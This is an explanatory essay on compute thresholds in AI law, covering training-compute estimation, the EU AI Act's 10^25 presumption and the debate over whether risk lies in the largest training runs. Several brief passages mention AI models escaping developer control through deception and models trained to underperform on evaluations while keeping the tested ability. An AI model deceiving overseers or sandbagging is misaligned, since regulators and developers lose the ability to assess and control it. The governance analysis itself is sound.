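# Compute thresholds in AI law and the assumption that risk lies in the largest training runs

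## Training compute, thresholds and open-weight models

A compute threshold is a rule in AI law that imposes legal duties on a model, or the company behind it, once training the model has used more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations in the AI Act of 2024, while California, New York and South Korea chose 10^26. Legislators wanted to regulate the few models that might cause very large-scale damage and leave other developers mostly alone. This approach makes sense only if the most dangerous models are also the ones trained with the most compute, and it is disputed how far that is true and for how long. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, allows that the compute needed for dangerous abilities may fall over time, which would put those abilities within reach of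 more people.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turn an input into an output through long chains of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts those numbers. The training text is split into tokens, which are roughly the length of a short word. For each token, the computer runs the model forward to get a prediction, then works backward through the same parameters to find how each should change to improve the prediction.

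The forward pass costs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice that. Together they make six operations for every parameter and every token, which is where the usual estimate comes from. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

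A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters (10^11), trained on 10 trillion tokens of text (10^13), would require 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP of training compute. That is 60 per cent of the European threshold and 6 per cent of the Californian one. A model of the same size would cross the European threshold at about 17 trillion tokens and the Californian threshold at about 170 trillion.

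Because the estimate depends on both parameters and training tokens, a model's size alone does not determine how much compute went into it. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a small language model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another example has six times as many parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, and it took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

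A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. For one model, the Commission assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations per second. On those assumptions, the invented model needs about 3.4 million chip-hours, or two weeks on 10,000 chips. Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts any estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent.

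The short formula assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is used to process every token. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, a design with many parallel blocks, the "experts", and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token. The other blocks do no arithmetic for that token in either the forward or the backward pass. P therefore has to be the number of active parameters, those used for a given token. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, takes the same 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens as the dense model above, although it needs far more memory. Using the full trillion in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model over the European threshold. The Commission offers the short formula only for some dense models, but its more general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations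 in each pass, also includes only the active parameters.

FLOP counts the total operations in a computation, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. The two are easy to confuse, even for lawyers. As Koopmanschap and Barten note, a threshold can use either. The American executive order of 2023 used a total for training runs and a speed in a reporting rule for cloud companies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts that rule's threshold at clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster of exactly that speed, running at full capacity, would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, mistakenly gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", which would describe a machine a million times faster than that cluster. The Korean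 threshold, like the European and Californian ones, is a total.

### The stages of a model's life

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which gives it most of its general knowledge and skill. The Commission reads the AI Act to mean that a model's lifecycle begins when this run starts, and that later changes by the same developer do not create a new model.

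Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. A developer may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. The European, Californian and New York rules all add the compute used in post-training to the pretraining total.

Inference is the use of the finished model, and a count of training operations does not include it. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per active parameter per token. The invented model would have to process 30 trillion tokens for its users before inference had used as much compute as training. A developer can also let a model work longer on a hard question, which often gives better answers but uses more inference compute.

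An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse some requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this for the copies other people hold. Users can also train the model further, including in ways that undo its safety training. Most importantly for compute thresholds, whoever downloads the weights gets the result of the training run without paying for it, and needs only enough hardware for inference or a little fine-tuning.

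### What the laws mean by catastrophic and systemic risk

California's definition is more concrete. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived by AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The bill text published by the New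 York State Senate (2026) repeats the definition almost word for word.

The EU's term, systemic risk, is wider and vaguer. It covers risks that are specific to "high-impact capabilities", can spread at scale and have a significant effect on the European market, either through a model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the European standard moves as models improve, as the Commission expects. California's harm thresholds of fifty people and a billion dollars are fixed, although the statute applies them only to models above its compute threshold.

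### What a trigger has to do

A trigger is the fact about a model or company that brings legal duties into effect. The definitions of harm above cannot serve as triggers by themselves, because nobody knows whether a model would help to kill fifty people until someone has tested it carefully or the deaths have occurred, and the laws require the developer to do that testing. They also require the developer to publish a safety plan, assess risks before release and protect the weights against theft. These duties do little good if they begin after an accident. For an open-weight model, they do little good if they begin after release, even if no accident has happened, because nobody can recall the copies.

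Legislators wanted a measure that developers can know early. Training compute suits them because developers must plan a large run and reserve the chips beforehand. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold, and the Commission expects developers to estimate compute before the large pretraining run starts. California's law covers a developer that has begun training a model and intends to use enough compute to exceed the state's threshold.

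California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third. Ansari finds that the European and American rules rely on figures the developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

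Passing a compute threshold can have different consequences. In California, a developer whose model passes 10^26 operations has duties under the statute from then on, with a heavier set for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Other thresholds only identify models for a closer look. The Commission uses a second, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as a first sign that a model is "general-purpose" and so falls under this part of the AI Act. It would still exclude a model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech, because that model can do only one narrow thing. The 10^25 threshold is between these two kinds, since the duties are presumed to apply but the developer may try to show that they should not apply to its model.

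If a compute threshold that imposes duties is too low, developers of harmless models bear a real burden. If a screening threshold is too low, the result is an unnecessary review. If either kind is too high, a dangerous model below it faces neither duties nor review, unless the regulator has some other way to reach it. Calling a compute threshold "only a filter" is therefore a fair reply to the complaint that it catches too much, but not to the complaint that it misses dangerous models.

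### Where thresholds are law

The American federal threshold came first. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari credits it with showing that compute-based reporting is administratively workable, but notes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company had reason to cheat.

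South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the science ministry's notice for the act's implementing decree classes systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP as "high-performance AI". Eichen says duties apply only if such a system is also state of the art and could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Its developer must then manage risks throughout the system's life and report safety incidents to the ministry within 24 hours. The ministry is generally holding back fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters.

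The legal basis for Korea's 10^26 threshold is less certain than the figure itself. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the decree signed on 21 January 2026 left out the safety provisions announced during drafting. Eichen and the American guide both treat 10^26 as the threshold in use, which is probably a better indication of how the ministry will act, but neither explains the discrepancy.

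Two more American states have followed California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed that state's act on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. The EU's threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026.

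| Jurisdiction | Training compute (total operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Executive Order 14110) | More than 10^26 | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| European Union (AI Act) | More than 10^25 | Duties apply since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California (SB 53) | More than 10^26 | Enacted 29 September 2025, in force |
| New York (RAISE Act) | More than 10^26 | Amended 27 March 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
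| Illinois (SB 315) | Act modelled in large part on California's and New York's | Signed 6 July 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | At least 10^26, plus two further conditions | In effect since 22 January 2026, fines mostly deferred |

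## The argument that danger sits in the largest training runs

The argument behind these thresholds is slightly older than the laws. In July 2023, three months before President Biden's executive order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed special rules for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and escaping human control through deception. Because the rules would apply during development, the definition had to identify these models before anyone had built them. One option the paper listed was to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not firmly recommend this option, and said that none of the definitions it considered seemed fully satisfying.

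Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, went on to defend that option at length. None of the three papers sets out its reasoning as numbered premises, but all of them rely on the same four:

1. Compute tracks capability: models trained with more compute can do more.
2. Capability tracks severe risk: models that can do more can also do more damage.
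3. Dangerous capability appears first in the largest training runs, and spreads slowly enough for governments and companies to respond.
4. Few developers work at that scale, and regulators can identify them in advance.

If all four premises hold, catastrophic AI risk lies mainly in the few most capable models, which come from the largest training runs. This is the frontier-concentration view, and it would justify using a compute threshold to select the risky models.

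### Why the argument needs all four

If compute were not linked to capability, a compute threshold would only pick out expensive models. The link rests on scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes. These laws relate training compute to a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, but particular abilities improve less smoothly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a near miss. Anderljung and colleagues answer that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, since a self-driving car either crashes or does not. If the jumps are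 real, they are a reason to watch the largest models closely, but they also make it harder to decide where to set the threshold.

Heim and Koessler give two reasons why risk should rise with capability. A more capable model is more dangerous if someone misuses it, or if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. People also use such a model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures do more harm. They add that more capable models may fail less often, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. If risk did not rise with capability, a threshold would select more capable models that were no more dangerous than others.

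The argument so far establishes only that larger models tend to be riskier. To conclude that a regulator can safely ignore models below the threshold, one must also assume that any dangerous ability in a smaller model appeared earlier in a larger one, which was watched more closely, and that this left time to prepare. Pistillo and colleagues hope that responsible development of the most advanced models will let people understand what those models can do, and build defences where needed, before the same abilities spread.

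Anderljung and colleagues are less reassuring about how much time there is. They report that other developers commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one or two years, and sometimes sooner. DeepMind appears to have developed Gopher, a language model that beat GPT-3 on many tests, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. The leak matters much more for a threshold, because Gopher came from another large company, which a rule for large developers would also cover, while anyone could download the leaked weights. Anderljung and colleagues treat fast spread as a reason to regulate early, before release. It is, but it also shortens the time gained by regulating the largest runs.

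If thousands of developers could train models at the scale in question, a threshold might still sort the models correctly, but no regulator could keep up. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explicitly assumes that frontier training needs such large and costly infrastructure that governments can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Belfield adds that the case would be much weaker if scaling laws began to fail or algorithms improved significantly. Anderljung and colleagues, who also support the argument, had acknowledged a similar weakness a year earlier. They wrote that if millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to regulate how people use them and to protect against the dangerous uses.

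### Why compute, and why only as a filter

Legislators could have based thresholds on the number of parameters, the quantity of data or test scores. The case for using compute instead is mostly practical. A developer can calculate it cheaply before training. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a worse model. A developer could evade a threshold based on test scores by training a model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability the test is meant to detect. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies can check compute use without seeing the model or its data, though existing rules still rely on developers' own figures.

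A compute threshold also spares small firms, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, though they admit that the price they assumed is optimistic. Few start-ups or university groups can pay that, and a company that can is probably able to pay for safety tests too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends excluding consumer-scale computing from such rules, partly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power.

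This protection weakens over time if the threshold stays fixed. The computing power that a dollar buys was doubling about every two years, so more developers can afford to cross the threshold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The number of developers may grow more slowly, since one company can train many models, but regulators will still have many more models to review.

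These merits do not show that compute measures danger, and Heim and Koessler do not claim that it does. They describe three links, from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk, and say that none is exact. Errors accumulate from one link to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each link had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation, and that each quantity affected later ones only through the next. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

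For this reason Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, treat compute as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should trigger relatively light duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, and any more burdensome safeguards should depend on the test results. Other fields of law work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then assesses the ecological risk in detail. A filter can work even if the overall correlation is weak, as long as nearly all the models below the threshold are harmless. That is a separate claim and in some ways harder to establish, because nobody is required to examine those models.

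### Small models trained on biology

Small specialised models are an obvious test of the premise that severe risk rises with capability. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, designs molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. When researchers reversed that preference, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. Pistillo and colleagues cite this as evidence that not all risk comes from large models. They also mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took far less compute to train than a leading language model. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models.

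MegaSyn has a dangerous ability but almost no general capability, which shows that the argument uses "capability" in two senses. Scaling laws concern general capability, whereas severe risk comes from particular dangerous abilities. The two plausibly grow together in a general-purpose model, because a model that learns a great deal about everything also learns chemistry, but they need not do so in a specialised one. To turn a list of toxic molecules into a weapon, someone would still have to make one of the substances and deliver it. Helping a beginner through those steps is closer to what Anderljung and colleagues feared from large general models.

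Their paper excludes narrow models from its definition of frontier AI, even dangerous ones. They reason that the harm from a narrow model is usually intended or at least foreseen, so existing law should already cover it and courts can more easily hold the developer liable. That reasoning works for someone who builds a model to design poisons, but less well for MegaSyn, whose ordinary purpose is to find medicines.

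The 2023 executive order, by contrast, gave biology its own threshold. Its reporting duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", meaning mostly DNA, RNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as high. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, a run of that size costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The premise that few developers work at the relevant scale therefore fails in biology too. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for biological models at all, since data quality matters more for these tools and there is little research on how they scale.

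Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thought the biological threshold was probably too low and too easy to avoid. One model, xTrimoPGLM, already exceeded it by a factor of six, and many others were within a factor of ten of it, yet they did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Galactica, for example, a 120-billion-parameter science model, can work with biological sequences even though they were not its main training data. According to Hooker, the biological threshold was the only compute threshold for a specific field as of 2024, and it lapsed with the order.

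The tendency for severe risk to rise with capability holds, at most, among general-purpose models. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations may select the riskiest of these, but not necessarily the riskiest models of every kind. Dangerous specialised models need other rules, and Anderljung and colleagues said that filling any gaps in existing law would be urgent.

### Hooker's objection and the filter reply

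Hooker's wider objection also applies to large general models. Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, though the paper notes that its authors do not all endorse every claim. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents a shorter version of the objection for policymakers.

According to Hooker, the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Developers can get more out of less compute through better data, better training methods, and distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. It is also hard to predict what larger models will be able to do. Scaling laws forecast loss, but many particular abilities improve erratically, and researchers often fit the laws to fewer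 than a hundred models. A legislature that sets a threshold above existing models is in effect forecasting what much larger ones will do, which is where forecasts are least reliable.

Hooker also found that no policy explained the choice of 10^25 or 10^26 operations as a threshold. Some harms, such as toxic output and leaks of memorised private data, do grow with scale, but they already appear in models trained with far less compute. Under a compute threshold, two models trained with the same number of operations are also classed as equally risky, even if only one of them has had safety training.

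The complaint about the numbers is stronger than the comparison between Aya and BLOOM, which is in parameters, not operations, and so does not directly show how much compute matters. Heim and Koessler argue that in 2024 a threshold of 10^25 operations covered models at the frontier, while 10^26 covered only models beyond it, whose abilities were the hardest to predict. That explains where the thresholds stood relative to existing models, but it does not connect either number to any particular harm.

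Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misses what thresholds are for. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes the intended system as having two stages, in which compute determines which models to evaluate and the evaluations inform the rules for releasing them. If so, it matters much less that compute is a poor measure of risk, because the evaluations should detect the difference between a model with safety training and one without.

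Hooker predicts that as smaller models improve, some below the threshold will deserve an audit but escape one. Heim and Koessler expect the relation between compute and risk to change gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust, and they wanted officials to review the American threshold at least every couple of months. Legislatures seldom amend statutes that quickly, though a regulator with delegated powers might be able to. How much slow revision matters depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that algorithmic progress in language models is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months.

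The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Hooker would accept compute as one ingredient in an index of risk, and Heim and Koessler would add other measures as scaling laws weaken. They disagree about whether compute alone is enough for the initial screening of models. In April 2026, Ansari also doubted that the European threshold meaningfully separates high-risk systems from the rest, but for a different reason. The threshold is fixed, while the compute behind leading systems has doubled about every six months. This suggests the threshold will catch too many models, whereas Hooker mainly worries that it will miss some.

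### Conviction or convenience

A legislature can adopt a compute threshold without holding the frontier-concentration view, which is that catastrophic risk sits in the largest training runs. It may instead have needed a line that developers can check for themselves, and chosen compute because it is easy to measure, known early and undemanding for small firms. The reason affects how much a counterexample matters. A few dangerous small models would count against a threshold based on the frontier-concentration view, but a legislature that chose compute for convenience could accept them in exchange for a simple rule. It could not accept many, because even a convenient threshold only works if most of the models it exempts are harmless.

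A compute threshold looks the same whether legislators use compute only as a convenient proxy for risk or believe that scale itself makes a model dangerous, so evidence of their view has to come from the surrounding provisions. Heim and Koessler point out that Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets a developer argue that its model is not risky even though it meets the threshold. Legislators would have little reason to allow this if they believed that scale itself made a model dangerous.

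Both the AI Act and the executive order can also reach models below their main compute thresholds. The AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones, based on factors such as its training data and number of users. Its drafters evidently expected a compute threshold to miss some of these models. The executive order's biological threshold is even clearer evidence that its drafters did not think all the danger lay in the largest runs, because it required reports on models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

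The rules for updating a threshold are harder to interpret. If officials must lower it as algorithms improve, it is meant to track a level of danger, but if they raise it because more companies can afford to cross it, it is meant to limit the regulator's workload. The AI Act fits either reading because it requires the Commission to take account of both algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency. Heim and Koessler observe that better algorithms make a model trained with a given amount of compute more capable, while cheaper hardware only lets more developers train it.

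The assumption that risk lies at the frontier can be part of a law's definitions as well as its compute threshold. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, even though it treats compute only as a rebuttable presumption. California's definition of catastrophic risk is similar, since it covers only harm from models above the state's threshold. Yet the California act also contains a finding that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, which suggests that the legislature saw its threshold as a starting point.

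## The EU AI Act's presumption at 10^25 operations

Under the AI Act, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the heavier duties should not apply, and the European Commission can impose those duties on a model below the threshold. If both exceptions worked well, the Act would depend little on the assumption that risk lies in the largest training runs, because officials could reclassify models that the threshold had misclassified.

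### Which models have systemic risk

This part of the Act covers only general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A tool that only designs molecules, such as MegaSyn, falls outside these rules however dangerous it is.

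The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition may exclude dangerous models behind the frontier. A model two years behind the best might still give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The danger would be severe, but on a literal reading it would not be a systemic risk, because the model's overall capabilities would not match those of the most advanced models. The Commission could answer that the model matches them in the one ability that matters. The definition does not settle whether to compare models ability by ability or as a whole.

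Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, so compute is legally only evidence of capability.

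A developer whose model matches the best ones with less than 10^25 operations of training compute therefore already meets the first condition and should report it. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page supports this reading, since it applies the duty to models that meet the compute threshold or have high-impact capabilities. However, such a developer has little guidance, because Article 51 still contains no benchmarks or indicators, although the Act requires the Commission to supplement the threshold with them when necessary. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls the whole first condition the "compute threshold condition", which is probably how most developers understand it.

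### Notice, rebuttal and designation

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may submit arguments with the notification that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof. If the arguments are not well enough substantiated, the Commission must reject them, and the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

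A developer rebutting the presumption has to base its case on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Because the Act compares capabilities with those of the most advanced models, the obvious argument is that the model trails them, and this gets easier to argue every year. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations was close to the best in 2023, but one trained with the same compute and ordinary methods in 2026 is likely to be well behind. Rebuttal can therefore relieve developers whose models an ageing threshold covers by mistake, but only one model at a time and under a provision that the Act reserves for exceptional cases. It does not address dangerous models below the threshold.

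For those the Act relies on designation, where the burden is reversed and the Commission has to make the case. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Either way it must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduce:

- the number of parameters
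- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach within the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

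The annex does not weight its seven criteria or set a minimum score, so the Commission has wide discretion. Three of the criteria measure the scale of the model or its training, including compute, and two measure how many people use the model. Only the evaluation results directly measure what the model can do.

A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

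### What the status changes

Every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties under the Act, mostly about documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds four for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole Union
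- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Systemic-risk status matters even more for openly licensed models, because it also removes an exemption. The Act normally excuses their developers from preparing technical documentation, from informing the businesses that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. An open-weight model whose licence restricts who may use it would probably not qualify.

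| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Model that qualifies for the open-source exemption | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
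| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The developer of an open model just below the threshold therefore has two of these duties, while the developer of one just above it has all of them. Some of the added duties are a poor fit for open models. Protecting weights against theft makes sense before release but achieves little once anyone can download them, and a developer cannot easily track incidents on other people's computers.

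Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these duties. According to the Commission, the office can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its global annual turnover. It can also have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although a recall could not reach copies that people have already downloaded. The office starts with technical discussions with developers and uses its formal powers when these are not enough.

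### What counts as training compute

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting training into stages. The Act's explanation of its classification rules, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, includes compute used for any activity meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model).

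Generating synthetic data can add a lot of compute to a model's total. Suppose a developer uses a model with 500 billion active parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of text, and then trains a much smaller model on them. Writing the text requires only forward passes, at about two operations per active parameter per token, so it takes 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 10^25, operations. Any training on that text would take the small model over the threshold. This partly addresses Hooker's point that distillation lets developers get more from less compute, because the small model's total includes the compute used to write its training data. The calculation is harder if the text comes from another company's closed model, since the developer may not know how many active parameters that model has.

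The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 fill in much of the detail. They are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so developers have good reason to follow them.

### The one-third rule

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Thousands of businesses fine-tune existing models, and it would be unworkable to treat them all as developers of new ones. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification is an indication of such a change.

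Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight Meta model with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. A company modifying the model would become a developer if it used a third of that amount, or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning the model on 10 billion tokens would take 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 10^10, or about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, roughly one five-hundredth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the company would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion further tokens.

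If the modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot reasonably estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed in an earlier draft that no existing modification was large enough to make anyone the developer of a model with systemic risk, and the rule was meant mainly for future modifications.

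The rule keeps small firms out of a regime designed for large developers, but compute is a particularly weak proxy for how much a modification changes a model's risk. Removing a model's safety training takes very little compute and can make the model much more dangerous. A company that relied only on the one-third figure would conclude that such a change gave it no new duties. The figure is only indicative, however, so the Commission could still find that the change significantly alters systemic risk.

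### Why 10^25, and how many models exceed it

The EU's negotiators settled on the threshold in late 2023. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models and that only a handful of companies were developing them. At the time, a threshold of 10^25 operations included the leading models and almost nothing else. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The start-up Inflection reported using 10^25 for Inflection-2.

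Recital 111 describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and 10^25 operations as an "initial threshold" to be adjusted over time.

Epoch AI's list, last added to in mid-2025, includes 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 operations. They came from twelve companies, including three in China and one in Saudi Arabia. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. It does not count fine-tuned versions separately. It also looked for models in biology, audio generation and game-playing that reached the threshold, and found none.

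The count is uncertain. Epoch AI describes only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative, and it gives no figure for eight models. Where developers published too little, it often inferred the compute from the model's test scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Outsiders can recognise a very large training run this way, but they cannot reliably classify a model close to 10^25, so regulators still need the developers' own figures.

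The number in late 2026 must be higher, though Epoch AI's list does not show by how much. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 times the European threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an April 2026 article for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 operations in the following months.

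A higher threshold would only postpone the problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave median projections of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528 models, and even the lowest is well above the 33 that Epoch AI had found over the present threshold by mid-2025. The report concludes that regulators using a fixed threshold must either cope with many qualifying models or keep raising it.

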